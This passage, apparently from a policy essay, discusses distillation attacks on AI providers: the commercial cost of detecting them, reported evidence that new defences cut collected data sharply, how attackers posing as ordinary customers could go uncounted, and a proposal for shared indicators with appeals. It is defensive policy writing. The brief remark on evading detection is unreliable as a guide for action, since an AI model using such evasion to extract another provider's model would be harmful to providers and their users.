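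Commercial interests are harder to deal with. A provider that explains how it recognises attackers helps them change their methods. It may also lose money by looking for them, since distillers pay for what they use. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic said in October that it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing such traffic, and that doing nothing would be easier for the industry.

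Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But a provider can measure only the distillation it recognises. If an attacker learned to look like an ordinary customer, the data they collected would go uncounted, and the defence would seem more effective than it was. Other providers might notice that attacker if they had the right indicators.

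Sharing indicators also spreads mistakes. The American agencies advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An innocent company that used the same reseller's address as a suspected distiller might get worse answers from several providers at once and never learn why. Shared records should therefore include the reason for each link, a confidence level and an expiry date, and there should be a way to appeal.

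A practical arrangement would combine a public record with confidential sharing between providers. The record would give each case's dates, target system, phases and likely goal, and whether it was an attack or a demonstration. Providers would privately exchange accounts, addresses and prompt patterns. For serious accusations, an independent body could inspect the logs, hear the accused company's response to the specific evidence, and then confirm or reject an attribution like Anthropic's without exposing users or detection methods.
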